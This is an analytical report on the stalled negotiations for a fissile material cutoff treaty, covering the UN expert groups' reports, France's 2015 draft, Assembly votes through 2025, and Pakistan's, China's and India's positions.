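| Umbrella treaty takes effect | 400 kg, 50 devices | 800 kg, 100 devices | 50 devices |
| First protocol takes effect | 480 kg, 60 devices | 880 kg, 110 devices | 50 devices |
| Second protocol, if states agree on one | 480 kg, 60 devices | 640 kg, 80 devices | 20 devices |

Both governments can sign an umbrella treaty without giving way at the start. The larger state accepts no cut in its existing weapon material, while the smaller one can say that the treaty recognises existing stocks as a subject and sets a date for discussing them. The 1995 Shannon mandate allowed a similar compromise, but it only let delegations raise the subject, whereas an umbrella treaty could oblige them to negotiate about it.

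The umbrella treaty alone would not stop any production, because the ban is in the first protocol. Each state in the example makes enough plutonium for ten more devices while that protocol is being negotiated, and a state that expected the ban soon might speed up production. Governments could reduce this problem by promising to halt production during the negotiations, or by negotiating the first protocol together with the umbrella treaty. Negotiating them together would bring back much of the difficulty the framework was supposed to postpone.

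Câmara and Mian meant the second protocol to reduce stocks to what current arsenals need. A state with a larger arsenal would keep more material, so this protocol would not make the two states equal either.

### What supporters of including stocks would give up

A government that wants existing stocks covered would mainly lose leverage. Before the first protocol is complete, it can withhold its agreement to the production ban. Afterwards, the states with the largest stocks already have the ban they wanted and much less reason to continue negotiating. If the states in the example never conclude the second protocol, the smaller one has stopped production and is still 50 devices behind. Pakistan's complaint about freezing the asymmetries would then apply almost exactly.

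Podvig reports that countries without nuclear weapons similarly worry that a treaty with no obligation to reduce stocks would leave them no influence over disarmament. Some point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament negotiations but gives the other members few ways to hold them to it.

Câmara cited climate diplomacy as evidence that the framework model works. States agreed on a general convention in 1992, then added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Nearly every country has joined the original convention, which is good evidence that a framework can attract members. It is much weaker evidence that they will all accept harder obligations later. The United States joined the convention but never ratified Kyoto, so it was not bound by the protocol's emission limits. A nuclear-armed state could likewise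 accept the production ban and stay out of the protocol on weapon material.

There are several ways to protect states that want stocks covered, each with a drawback:

- A deadline for the second protocol, which the experts' wording allows for, would make delay more embarrassing. It could not make governments agree.
- The first protocol could take effect only when the second was ready. This would preserve leverage, but the dispute over stocks would then hold up the production ban, much as it does now.
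- The production ban could expire if states missed the deadline. Any member that regretted the ban could then end it by stalling.
- The treaty could include a firm commitment to eliminate all weapon-usable material, even if its specific prohibitions covered only new production. Podvig suggests this compromise. He concedes that such a commitment would be difficult to enforce, but it could be more specific than the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would extend to nuclear-armed states outside that treaty if they joined.

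Podvig's suggestion seems the most practical of these because it gives the supporters something at the start without putting the production ban at risk. It would be stronger if the treaty's inspection system could also accept old weapon material, as he proposes.

The first protocol would also benefit supporters. If India classed the reactor-grade plutonium that worries several Pakistani experts as civilian, inspectors would monitor it years before anyone negotiated about weapon material. To keep it out of the first protocol, India would presumably have to openly assign it to its weapon programme. This could be more useful to Pakistan than a vague promise of later cuts, though it would leave India's weapon stock untouched.

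The benefit depends on how the umbrella treaty defines fissile material, because a weapons-grade definition would leave this plutonium out. Negotiators can therefore use a framework to postpone the argument about scope, but they would have to settle much of the argument about definitions first, knowing how their choice would affect the protocols.

The umbrella's reporting rules could be another early obstacle. Although Câmara said that a broad and simple framework would preserve every delegation's position, an annual inventory would be a large concession for most nuclear-armed states, since only the United States and the United Kingdom have published official figures for their weapon material. Israel could hardly submit a full inventory without acknowledging its arsenal. Câmara and Mian added that states could backdate their inventories to when they stopped producing for weapons, which would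 make the reports more informative and probably even less welcome. Negotiators could drop the inventory to attract more members, but those who want stocks covered would then lose the only part of the umbrella that would give them new information about stocks from the start.

In Câmara and Mian's version of the framework, the members of the umbrella treaty would negotiate the protocols, which could be an important procedural advantage. If the Conference on Disarmament approved the treaty, the treaty's members could continue under their own rules, without having to adopt a new programme of work in Geneva each January. A state that relied on its veto in the Conference might therefore block the treaty, or insist that the treaty's members also decide by consensus.

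### Further study of inspections and their cost

The experts concluded that the verification models needed more work "to determine how they might work in practice". They also wanted an assessment of the resources that the possible verification and institutional arrangements would require, according to Meyer's *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report*.

These requests are more specific than a general call for research, and analysts could start on them without a political agreement. They could take one definition, list the plants it covers, decide how often inspectors should visit each, and add up the inspection days and equipment needed. Repeating this for other definitions would show which choices affect the cost most. The 1996 Brookhaven study did this for three options, but its list of plants is out of date. A new study could also compare the cost of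 using the IAEA with that of setting up a new organisation.

Such a study would help with a circular problem. Governments want to know what inspections would cost before they decide how much the treaty should cover, but analysts cannot give a single figure until governments have decided. Estimates for different treaties would at least let negotiators see what each would cost. Negotiators would still have to decide how much risk of cheating to accept, and the request is somewhat at odds with Hulan's statement that there was little left to do except negotiate. But they could commission the work during the talks, so the gaps in it were no reason to delay them.

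### The recommendation to negotiate in Geneva

The preparatory group recommended that negotiations "begin without delay in the Conference on Disarmament", which was essentially what the first group had advised in 2015. According to Meyer, the first group had concluded that states' differing perspectives "should not be an obstacle to commencement of negotiations", and that the Shannon mandate remained the most suitable basis for starting them in the Conference.

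The preparatory group worked by consensus, so it probably could not have recommended negotiating the treaty outside the Conference on Disarmament. China and India had both defended the Conference's role as negotiator in 2012, and either country's expert could have blocked a report that proposed another forum.

All 25 experts approved the report. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published a statement by Hulan urging the "immediate commencement of negotiations". Its announcement mentioned no national statements or reservations. The experts had little need for them because the menu left rival options open and the group's rules protected each government's position in later talks. Experts from Egypt, which had pressed for a reference to stockpiles, and from India, which wanted the treaty to cover only future production, could therefore approve the same report.

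## What happened after the reports were delivered?

Neither report led to negotiations. The first report had more practical effect than the second. France drew on the first group's discussions when it drafted a complete treaty in 2015, and the 2017–18 experts built on the group's report. The second report led mainly to a resolution asking governments to study it and the Conference on Disarmament to do more expert work. By December 2026 the Conference had still not begun to negotiate, and several governments that had objected in 2012 were giving much the same reasons.

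### France's draft treaty

President François Hollande announced on 19 February 2015, six weeks before the first group finished, that France would propose a treaty text. The Conference debated the cutoff a week later. Of the 19 states that spoke, 16 had an expert in the group. Gandenberger (2015), in *CD members re-share views on a fissile material cut-off treaty*, reported that the speakers repeated their well-known positions, so the debate gave no sign that a year of expert meetings had changed any government's mind. It is weak evidence about what governments might have accepted, though, because diplomats rarely reveal concessions before the bargaining starts.

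France tabled its draft on 9 April, a week after the experts adopted their report. The official version, the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on FMCT* (2015), is dated 7 May, so outsiders could not yet read it, but France had taken part in the group and knew its contents. In the note accompanying its *French draft for a Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Material* (2015), the French government says it built on the group's discussions in particular. It also used the American draft of 2006 and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' draft of 2009, and took wording from the treaties banning chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

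Where the experts had listed options, France had to choose:

| Question | France's choice | Nearest option in the experts' report |
|---|---|---|
| What is fissile material? | uranium at 20 per cent or more; separated plutonium, unless at least 80 per cent is plutonium-238 | unirradiated direct-use material |
| What counts as production? | enriching uranium to that level, or separating fissile material from fuel | enrichment and reprocessing only |
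| Which existing stocks are covered? | civilian material, and military material that a state has declared excess | partial coverage, leaving out material kept for weapons |
| What do inspectors check? | enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the fissile material they make, with challenge inspections | the focused approach |
| Who inspects? | a small new organisation that works with the IAEA | between a new body and the IAEA |
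| When does it take effect? | when the five nuclear powers of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ratify it | ratification by particular states |

France's draft shows the group's influence most clearly in its part on existing stocks. France based the draft on the Shannon mandate and banned only future production, but added an article on civilian and excess material to reflect the attention the experts had paid to both. The article would cover very different shares of each country's plutonium. Based on figures for the start of 2025, it would cover 99.5 of France's roughly 105 tonnes. It would cover only 66 of Russia's 194 tonnes for certain, plus up to 40 more if Russia declared them excess. The first protocol that Câmara and Mian proposed in 2018 covers nearly the same material. France offered no equivalent of their second protocol, on weapon material, which mattered most to Pakistan and Egypt.

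The group probably had less influence on the other choices. France wrote that it had already argued in international discussions for covering only the materials and plants that a cheating state could realistically use, partly to keep costs down. The focused approach follows directly from that position.

Drafting actual articles also exposed problems that a list of options can leave unresolved, such as how large a plant must be to require inspection. Under the draft, ordinary power-station fuel is not fissile material, but the enrichment plant that makes it would still have to be declared and inspected if its capacity exceeded a threshold. France left that threshold, and the one for reprocessing plants, blank for negotiators to fill in. If plants the size of Iran's pilot plant with 1,000 early centrifuges were exempt, two of them could together produce about 27 kilograms of uranium-235 a year,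 slightly more than the IAEA's rough amount for one device. Making it for weapons would break the treaty, but inspectors would not routinely visit either plant.

Another problem is what to do with old weapon plants. States would have to declare every production plant within 60 days, including those already dismantled. They would also have to close their weapon plants permanently and dismantle them where possible, or convert them. According to France's note, a state could convert a plant to civilian use or to a permitted military use such as making submarine fuel. The draft article mentions only civilian use, so it is unclear whether a navy could take over an old enrichment plant.

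France left the rules for checking naval fuel to a separate protocol, which it said might come later to avoid delaying the treaty. Until then, states could make new highly enriched uranium for submarines without any agreed way of checking that it stayed out of weapons. This seems a serious gap, given how much weapon-grade uranium some submarines carry, but closing it first would have delayed the whole treaty until states agreed on one of its hardest technical problems.

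The draft would add little for most countries. If a state without nuclear weapons already had full IAEA safeguards and an Additional Protocol, the treaty's executive council could decide, by a two-thirds majority, that the state needed no further inspections. The conference of all members would seek consensus on substantive matters and, if that failed, also decide by two-thirds. No single member could therefore block the treaty's routine business, the way any member of the Conference on Disarmament can block that body's work.

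The choice about entry into force is harder to defend. Its advantage is that Pakistan could not stop the treaty from taking effect, though each of the five recognised nuclear powers could. But all five had apparently already stopped making fissile material for weapons, so the treaty could take effect without closing any plant then producing such material. The treaty would still have some value, because it would turn four voluntary halts, and one that China had never declared, into binding, inspected commitments. India, Pakistan and North Korea could keep producing unless they joined.

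France presented the text at a side event in Geneva on 10 April and then submitted it to that spring's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ended without an agreed outcome. The draft shows that a government could turn the experts' options into treaty language within days of their final meeting. But no negotiations were under way, so it remained one government's proposal, with blanks for the numbers that negotiators would have to set.

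### From the first report to the second

On 7 December 2015, the UN General Assembly welcomed the first report in resolution 70/39. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the report within a year. It called on the Conference on Disarmament to "fully examine the report" and encouraged members to bring technical experts to Geneva. It also called on future negotiators to take the expert group's work into account.

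Only the Secretary-General could be relied on to act on the request, because the Conference on Disarmament was free to ignore it and treaty negotiations had not begun. The clearest institutional use of the 2015 report came the next year, when the General Assembly created the preparatory group and asked it to examine that report in producing its own.

The UN Secretary-General's *Universal Declaration on the Achievement of a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (2018), a progress report on disarmament, describes two attempts by the Conference to restart its own work during this period. Adrian Vierita of Romania, its first president in 2017, led it to set up a working group on the "way ahead", which looked for common ground on a programme of work. In 2018, under Ravinatha Aryasinha of Sri Lanka, members agreed to create five subsidiary bodies, each to discuss part of the agenda.

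Subsidiary body 2, coordinated by Robert Jan Gabriëlse of the Netherlands, was formally about preventing nuclear war but concentrated on a ban on producing fissile material. The five bodies had a mandate much like that of the expert groups. They were to find areas of agreement, deepen technical discussions with the help of experts, and consider possible measures, including legal instruments for negotiation. The important difference was that every member of the Conference had to accept the arrangement, including Pakistan and Israel, which had not been in either expert group.

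Body 2 also produced a report that the Conference adopted by consensus, as the Assembly noted that December. This was more than the Conference had managed on the subject in most years, but it is weak evidence that the expert groups had softened anyone's position. Members created the subsidiary bodies early in the year, months before the preparatory group finished in June, so the second expert report cannot have prompted the decision. Pakistan's willingness to talk about the treaty was not new either, since it had joined the Conference's debate in February 2015. Pakistan objected to starting negotiations, and the subsidiary body had no mandate to negotiate.

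### What the Assembly asked for in 2018

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 73/65 on 5 December 2018, repeating much of the 2015 text. It again urged the Conference to start negotiating, welcomed the experts' report and commended it to future negotiators. It asked the Secretary-General to send the report to Geneva before the 2019 session. It also drew governments' attention to the experts' call for measures that might build confidence and make it easier to begin talks.

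The Assembly made only one substantial new request in the resolution, urging the Conference on Disarmament to carry out the further study of verification and its cost that the preparatory group had recommended. The Assembly had twice created expert groups by majority vote, over Pakistan's opposition, and could have created a third to do this study. Because it gave the task to the Conference instead, the most practical of the experts' recommendations depended on the agreement of all 65 members.

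There were reasonable arguments for keeping the work inside the Conference. Creating a third group outside it might have given the impression that the treaty was not yet ready to negotiate. Work inside the Conference would also have included Pakistan and Israel. Still, the study did not depend on a diplomatic breakthrough, and a separate group could have started on it the following year.

### The "FMCT Friends"

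The next initiative relied less on experts. In March 2024 Japan's foreign minister, Yoko Kamikawa, chaired a UN Security Council meeting on nuclear disarmament and announced a new group of countries called the FMCT Friends, after the usual abbreviation for the treaty. Its aim, according to the text published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, is "to maintain and enhance political attention" to the cutoff. The group had 12 members, including Japan and the United States, according to Jiji Press' *上川外相、核物質禁止へ友好国グループ 宇宙平和利用で日米決議案* (2024).

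Kamimura (2024), in *Forming ‘FMCT Friends’ part of Japan’s efforts to increase momentum*, a Yomiuri newspaper report, wrote that Japan also specifically wanted to use the group to put pressure on China, which it was urging to declare a moratorium on production. Whether China declares one is a more useful test of the group than whether it attracts attention, because a declaration would change a government's stated position without needing consensus in Geneva. China had not made one by the mid-2020s.

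Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the group in New York on 23 September 2024, shortly before he left office. In *Opening Remarks by Prime Minister Kishida at the High-Level Meeting*, Kishida (2024) described the launch as the conclusion of his work on nuclear disarmament. The Japan Times (2024) reported that the 12 countries agreed to work together to start negotiations immediately.

The Friends' joint statement shows how much of this diplomacy is repetition. It says that the treaty "would represent a significant practical contribution" to disarmament and non-proliferation, in a sentence taken almost word for word from resolution 73/65. The 2015 resolution had called the treaty "a practical contribution", and the Assembly added "significant" in 2018.

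In 2018 the Assembly and the Friends also left out the word "internationally", a small change that may matter more. In 1993 and 2015 the Assembly had called for a treaty that was "internationally and effectively verifiable". The omission may just be tidier drafting, because the Assembly still named the Shannon mandate, which contains the full phrase, as the basis for negotiations. But the shorter wording would also fit a treaty without international inspectors, like the American draft of 2006.

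Japan has counted the group's creation as progress in itself. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic Bluebook 2025* (2025) lists the launch among Japan's practical efforts to involve nuclear-armed states in disarmament.

### What the votes show

The General Assembly has kept voting on the treaty, but by the mid-2020s the votes decided very little. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from that year's edition of Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee*. The last column gives the yes votes as a share of all votes cast, including abstentions.

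| Year | What the Assembly did | For | Against | Abstaining | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | urged the Conference to negotiate | 179 | 1 | 2 | 98% |
| 2012 | created the first expert group | 166 | 1 | 21 | 88% |
| 2016 | created the preparatory group | 158 | 2 | 9 | 93% |
| 2024 | adopted a short decision on the treaty | 176 | 2 | 8 | 95% |
| 2025 | kept the treaty on its agenda | 166 | 2 | 9 | 94% |

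The share in favour was higher in 2010, before either group existed, than in any of the later votes. But the Assembly was voting on different things, and some states disliked the idea of a small expert group more than that of a treaty, so the lower share later does not show that expert work reduced support for the treaty. There were ten fewer yes votes in 2025 than in 2024, but nine fewer states voted, the number against stayed the same, and only one more abstained, so the drop is not a sign of growing opposition.

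The Assembly's recent texts also asked for less. In 2013, 2014 and 2017, it passed short decisions instead of full resolutions while it waited for the results of expert work it had already commissioned. It returned to short decisions in 2024 and 2025, when no such group was working on the treaty.

Such figures can mislead. Egypt abstained in 2012 and 2016 and voted in favour in 2025, but it held the same view of the treaty before and after its experts sat in both groups. Its delegate explained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), that the decision only kept the item on the agenda, and that a credible treaty would still have to cover existing stocks. Egypt wanted "a fissile material treaty and not a fissile material cut off treaty". Cuba abstained, as it had in 2016, and again gave the exclusion of stockpiles as its reason.

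### Where governments stood in 2025 and 2026

Pakistan's position had, if anything, hardened. In 2024 the Assembly adopted its resolution on the Conference's annual report without a vote. In 2025 Pakistan voted for the equivalent resolution as a whole but against a paragraph that asked members to adopt a programme of work, bearing in mind the one from 2009 and other decisions and proposals. Pakistan objected that the 2009 programme had focused on negotiating a production ban under the Shannon mandate, and that a treaty limited to future production would leave existing arsenals intact.

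By 2025 Pakistan would not support even a request to keep in mind a programme it had accepted in 2009. Ten years after the first expert report, the paragraph's supporters named that programme as their model, although it predated both expert groups.

The United States joined the FMCT Friends in 2024 under President Joe Biden. In November 2025, under President Donald Trump, its delegate told the First Committee that the obstacle to nuclear disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". The delegate blamed China and Russia for refusing serious arms control, and pointed to China's rapid and secretive build-up. The remarks suggest little interest in more preparatory work, though they concerned disarmament in general and did not withdraw American support for a cutoff. At the same session the United States voted against setting up a group of scientific and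 technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, citing the cost.

Egypt voted for that new group but shared some of the doubts. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate warned that nuclear-armed states might use discussions of verification as a distraction from disarmament or a pretext for delay. The two governments disagreed about who was to blame for the lack of progress, but neither thought a shortage of expertise was the main problem.

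In 2025, the United States and Russia backed away from plutonium disposal, moving further from binding limits on existing stocks. A treaty like France's would depend on states voluntarily declaring such material to be excess, which now looks less likely.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in spring 2026 was another chance to renew political support for a cutoff treaty. After four weeks of talks, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that there was no consensus on the final text. The disagreement had causes other than the cutoff treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important one was a dispute between the United States and Iran over a sentence saying that Iran could never develop nuclear weapons.

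The failure still affected the cutoff's diplomatic standing. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also ended without agreement, so the last outcome accepted by all participants dates from 2010. They agreed then that the Conference on Disarmament should immediately begin negotiating a cutoff. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have therefore never jointly endorsed either expert report, and supporters of a cutoff still have to cite a commitment made two years before the Assembly created the first group.

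Of the main events since April 2015, only the French draft produced treaty language:

| Event | Used the expert work? | Visibly changed a government's position? | Produced treaty text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| French draft, 2015 | yes, especially on civilian and excess stocks | no | yes, but only as a national proposal |
| Resolution 70/39, 2015 | yes, asked for governments' views on it | no | no |
| Preparatory group, 2017–18 | yes, examined the first report | no | no, a menu of options |
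| Subsidiary body 2, 2018 | possibly the first report | no | no |
| Resolution 73/65, 2018 | yes, asked the Conference to continue it | no | no |
| FMCT Friends, 2024 | not part of its stated aim | no | no |
| Assembly votes, 2024 and 2025 | little sign of it | no; Egypt's vote changed but its demands did not | no |
| Review conference, 2026 | no agreed outcome | no | no |

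## Why did the reports not end the deadlock?

Pakistan blocked negotiations because of the treaty it expected them to produce, and neither expert group could change that expectation. The groups' rules also made it easier to list positions than to trade concessions, and in their reports both groups referred the treaty back to the Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan could block it again. Pakistan's interests seem to have mattered most, although other governments might well have obstructed negotiations if Pakistan had not.

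### What Pakistan objects to

Ambassador Zamir Akram explained Pakistan's position in February 2010, according to UN Geneva's *Pakistan Explains to Conference on Disarmament Rationale Behind Its Position* (2010). His main grievance was recent. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, had exempted India from restrictions that still applied to Pakistan. Akram listed four concerns:

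1. India could import nuclear material for civilian use and divert its own to weapons.
2. Safeguards were not foolproof, so India might secretly use the imports for weapons too.
3. This would widen the existing gap between the two countries' stocks.
4. The proposed treaty would ban only future production, so it would not be a disarmament measure.

The first concern is the easiest to quantify. Mian and Nayyar estimated in *Playing the Nuclear Game* that with imported fuel India could make up to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year in its uninspected power reactors. Its dedicated weapon reactors were making about 30 kilograms a year. By the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per device, 200 kilograms would be enough for 25 weapons. To make that much, India would have to refuel the power reactors faster and reprocess much more fuel.

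The size of the existing gap depends on what one counts. The table uses 2014 estimates from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014), converted into numbers of devices using the IAEA's rough amounts of material per device. It leaves out India's naval fuel, which is poorly suited to weapons because it is enriched to only about 30 per cent.

| Material | India | Pakistan |
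|---|---|---|
| Plutonium for weapons | 0.57 tonnes, about 70 devices | 0.17 tonnes, about 20 devices |
| Weapon-grade uranium for weapons | none listed | 3.1 tonnes, about 110 devices |
| Total made for weapons | about 70 devices | about 130 devices |
| Uninspected power-reactor plutonium | 5 tonnes, about 625 devices | none listed |
| Total with reactor plutonium | about 700 devices | about 130 devices |

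On these figures, Pakistan had almost twice as much material made for weapons as India, but less than a fifth as much once India's reactor plutonium is included. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, called Pakistan's worst case "completely over the top" in Arms Control Wonk's *Will Pakistan and India Break the Fissile Material Deadlock?* (2014). In that scenario, India uses its uninspected power reactors to make material for bombs, and its fast reactors run far better than other countries' have. Akram answered such doubts by saying that Pakistan had to respond to capabilities, not intentions.

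In Arms Control Today's *The South Asian Nuclear Balance*, published in October 2011, an interviewer suggested to Akram that an early cutoff might be in Pakistan's interest if India's advantage was going to grow. He replied that Pakistan first needed enough material for a deterrent it could rely on. He could not say how much, because that depended on what India did. The demand to include stocks therefore looks partly like a way of gaining time. Mian and Nayyar also saw other motives, including the military's wish for lighter, plutonium-based warheads and the nuclear establishment's wish to use its expensive new plants. In October 1998, Pakistan's foreign minister had said that government scientists saw no harm in signing a cutoff then, because the country had enough enriched material.

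Akram also named different conditions at different times. In 2011 he said Pakistan would enter negotiations, even under the ambiguous Shannon mandate, if it received an exemption like India's. When the interviewer pointed out that this would hardly help Pakistan make more weapon material, Akram answered that the principle of equal treatment was more important. In June 2014 he told the Conference that Pakistan would not join a consensus on starting negotiations unless the mandate explicitly included existing stocks. An expert group could meet neither condition, because the exemption needed the agreement of every member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the experts had to work from the Shannon mandate as it stood.

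In June 2014, while the first group was sitting, Akram explained what Pakistan meant by including stocks. The treaty would exempt only material in deployed warheads and in stored warhead components. Everything else would come under safeguards, including naval fuel, India's reactor plutonium and material set aside for new warheads. The International Panel on Fissile Materials noted that this would leave nuclear-armed states with no working stock for their weapon programmes, and suggested that Pakistan might intend to keep all its own material in components. As a fallback, Akram proposed that states reduce their working stocks to the minimum needed to maintain their arsenals.

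Krepon thought that no other nuclear-armed state would accept terms that exempted Pakistan's past production but covered everyone else's. That is probably right, but opening demands are rarely final. Pakistan might, for example, have settled for inspections of India's reactor plutonium and dropped its demands about working stocks, but nobody could find out without negotiations.

### Why Pakistan stayed outside

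Pakistan describes its absence from the groups as its own choice. *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons*, from its UN mission in Geneva and apparently dating from 2017, objects to the preparatory group's incomplete membership and its "divisive genesis, restrictive mandate and partial basis of work". "Divisive genesis" presumably refers to the Assembly's decision to create the group by vote. Pakistan added that it would not accept any of the group's conclusions, or any attempt to force the report on the Conference.

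Pakistan had rejected the earlier report in similar terms. The *Statement by Pakistan at the General Debate of the First Committee*, from its mission to the UN in Geneva, also said that states needed "absolute clarity" about a treaty's objectives and scope before starting substantive work. That condition was nearly impossible for an expert group to meet, because the experts could explain what each scope would involve, but only governments could choose one. Pakistan wanted governments to choose before the talks in which they would normally do so.

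Akram was more open to technical discussions inside the Conference. He told Arms Control Today that he had advised Australia and Japan to hold their expert meetings in the Conference, because it was not bound by work done elsewhere. Consistent with this, Pakistan accepted the Conference's own discussions of the treaty in 2018.

The complaint that the groups were incomplete is somewhat circular, since Pakistan's refusal to take part helped make them so. Its participation might not have changed much. India sat in both groups without visibly changing its position, and a Pakistani expert could have vetoed the reports. But the closed meetings might have been a good place to explore which inspections of Indian plutonium would reassure Pakistan, and Pakistan's absence ruled that out.

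### Do other states hide behind Pakistan?

China is the main state suspected of hiding its concerns behind Pakistan's veto. Andrea Berger reported in 2012 that many analysts and Conference representatives held this view, in *Finding the Right Home for FMCT Talks*, published by the Arms Control Association. She also recounted that in 1995 President Clinton hoped to announce that all five recognised nuclear powers had stopped producing weapon material, but dropped the plan after the signals from China and France became less positive.

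China has continued to resist even a voluntary halt to production. In November 2012, according to the United Nations record, only China and Pakistan voted against a paragraph calling for cutoff negotiations and for moratoriums on production in the meantime. China's delegate said a moratorium would not help negotiations start early. In 2022, a draft outcome document for the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference again called for moratoriums, but the drafters removed the call because China opposed it, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023*.

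None of this proves that China would block a treaty. China says it wants negotiations, and it sent experts to both groups. But it will not promise to pause production, so it probably does not mind if the negotiations start late.

Israel's case is different. Mian and Nayyar quote Benjamin Netanyahu telling Clinton in 1999, "We will never sign the treaty". According to Berger, Israel had nevertheless quietly promised not to hold up the start of negotiations. Israel could stay out of a treaty without Pakistan's veto, but the veto spares it pressure to join. India also benefits from the delay, because it can support the treaty in public while continuing to produce fissile material.

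Pakistan's defenders say it is not the only country standing in the way of a treaty. *Revisiting the FMCT*, a commentary in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, argued that negotiations would force other opponents to reveal themselves. In February 2010 Akram complained that critics were blaming Pakistan for a few months of inflexibility after other countries had held up the Conference for 12 years. The Stimson Center observed that Pakistan had no need to block anything during the Bush years, when the Conference was already stuck for other reasons. The Center also expected that if Pakistan ever let negotiations begin, it would drag them out until it had the material it wanted.

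The history supports a weaker version of the claim about hidden opponents. Without Pakistan's objection, the Conference might have started negotiations, as it did in 1998, but finishing them would still have required difficult concessions from China and India. Their decisions are also linked. Akram said that India would not discuss nuclear restraint with Pakistan alone because India's arsenal was not aimed only at Pakistan, which he took as a reference to China. A deal between India and Pakistan might therefore depend on what China was willing to do.

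Supporters of the treaty did not push very hard either. According to the UN General Assembly report, a few experts in the 2014–15 group noted that many of the treaty's expected benefits had already been achieved, since some major producers had stopped production and most countries had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments that think this have little reason to give up much to win Pakistan's agreement. In 2010, Mian and Nayyar thought the United States was reluctant to press Pakistan because it needed Pakistan's help in the war in Afghanistan.

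### What the groups' rules rewarded

The second explanation is that the groups were badly designed for finding compromises. Suppose an Indian expert had been willing to accept inspections of reactor plutonium if the treaty did not cover weapon stocks. Saying so would have revealed a possible concession, and no one in the group could have given India a binding promise in return. Adding India's preferred option to the list of treaty options carried no such risk. Every other expert faced the same choice, so the lists stayed long.

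Bargains also usually combine several issues, because a government that loses on one can gain on another. Elissa Golberg, who chaired the first group, told the First Committee that the experts had recognised that no issue could be dealt with in complete isolation (United Nations, *First Committee 10th meeting*, 2015). The experts could describe how scope, definitions and inspections affected one another but had no authority to trade concessions on one for concessions on another.

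Berger predicted the result soon after the Assembly created the first group. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, she argued that the consensus rule would keep controversial recommendations out of the report and leave a "lowest common denominator" of little use for starting talks. She called the group "essentially meaningless". But she also thought the consensus rule had probably made the group acceptable to its critics. Canada had proposed a similar group in 2011 but withdrew the proposal after non-aligned states and the five recognised nuclear powers objected.

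Canada could not simply have chosen better rules for the group. The Canadian Pugwash Group (2012), a disarmament organisation, reported that Canada had wanted a stronger text, with meetings starting in 2013, but had changed it to win the support of important states. The Assembly might not have created a group with the power to negotiate, and if it had, the group might have had to meet without China or Russia.

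The wording of the ban on negotiating was probably not the main obstacle. The Assembly left the words "but not negotiate" out of the preparatory group's mandate, and the experts still produced a menu of options. They still needed consensus, and their governments were still free to ignore whatever they agreed. Pakistan was also still absent, so even a complete compromise among the 25 experts would have lacked the one government that was openly blocking the Conference.

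### What the Ottawa roundtable expected

In March 2013, a year before the first group met, BASIC and two university centres brought experts and officials together in Ottawa to discuss the group's prospects. Lindborg's summary of the meeting records individual participants' points rather than an agreed forecast, but it is specific enough to check.

| What participants suggested | What happened |
|---|---|
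| The group might produce only a "lowest common denominator" | Mostly right. The experts recommended only what all 25 could accept, though they also recorded their disagreements. |
| It might still offer options and some concrete elements of a treaty | Right, for both groups. |
| It could make a joint statement that a treaty would be useful | Right. The 2014–15 experts agreed that a treaty could contribute practically to disarmament and non-proliferation. |
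| Pakistan would probably remain opposed | Right. |
| Uninterested states might treat the group as a "box ticking" exercise | Impossible to tell, because the meetings were closed. |
| The group could set an informal deadline and trigger movement in the Conference | Wrong about negotiations. The Conference held further discussions, but members had done that before. |
| Supporters would eventually need a new forum | Not yet tested. The Conference has not negotiated, and nobody has moved the treaty elsewhere. |

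The participants predicted what the experts would write more accurately than what governments would do with it. The hope for movement in the Conference rested on an informal deadline, but a deadline works only if missing it has consequences. The first group finished in April 2015, and no government faced any obvious consequences when the Conference failed to respond.

Some participants also warned that close government control would make the group less productive, because officials would repeat national positions instead of exploring ideas. The first group consisted mostly of diplomats, so the outcome is consistent with this warning. But no comparable group of independent experts worked under the same rules, so the outcome does not confirm the warning.

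### Were the groups worth having?

In June 2018 Heidi Hulan, the chair of the preparatory group, endorsed a description of its report as "two inches from a negotiating text", in an email that Sanders-Zakre quoted. Three months later Meyer gave the same report a failing grade and wrote that exercises of this kind "only provide an illusion of progress". Both thought that experts had done enough preparation, but Hulan wanted to hold the Conference to account for negotiating the treaty, while Meyer wanted the treaty negotiated outside it.

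Hulan's description may be fair about the text, but it is little evidence of how close negotiations were. Two complete drafts of the treaty already existed in 2012, and France produced another within days of the first group's last meeting. Governments have been a short step from a negotiating text for most of the Conference's deadlock.

Meyer's criticism goes further. He argued that the groups did harm by eroding the credibility of efforts to control nuclear weapons. For that to be true, they would probably have to have distracted governments from something better, and the evidence for this is weak in the case of the first group. In 2011 Austria, Mexico and Norway suggested working groups open to all UN members if the Conference remained blocked. According to the Arms Control Association, they withdrew the proposal after many countries worried that it would undermine the Conference. This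 bolder idea had therefore failed before the first expert group existed.

Meyer's argument is stronger against the second group, because its sponsors chose more expert work at the same session in which the General Assembly set up talks on banning nuclear weapons.

The Czech nuclear regulator, SÚJB, and Golberg assessed the first group more favorably, though both had been involved in it and so had reason to think well of it. SÚJB called the group's work the "most thorough and in-depth examination" of many of the treaty's questions since governments first proposed a cutoff. Golberg wrote that it had generated renewed interest and momentum, and recommended its style of discussion as a model for other forums.

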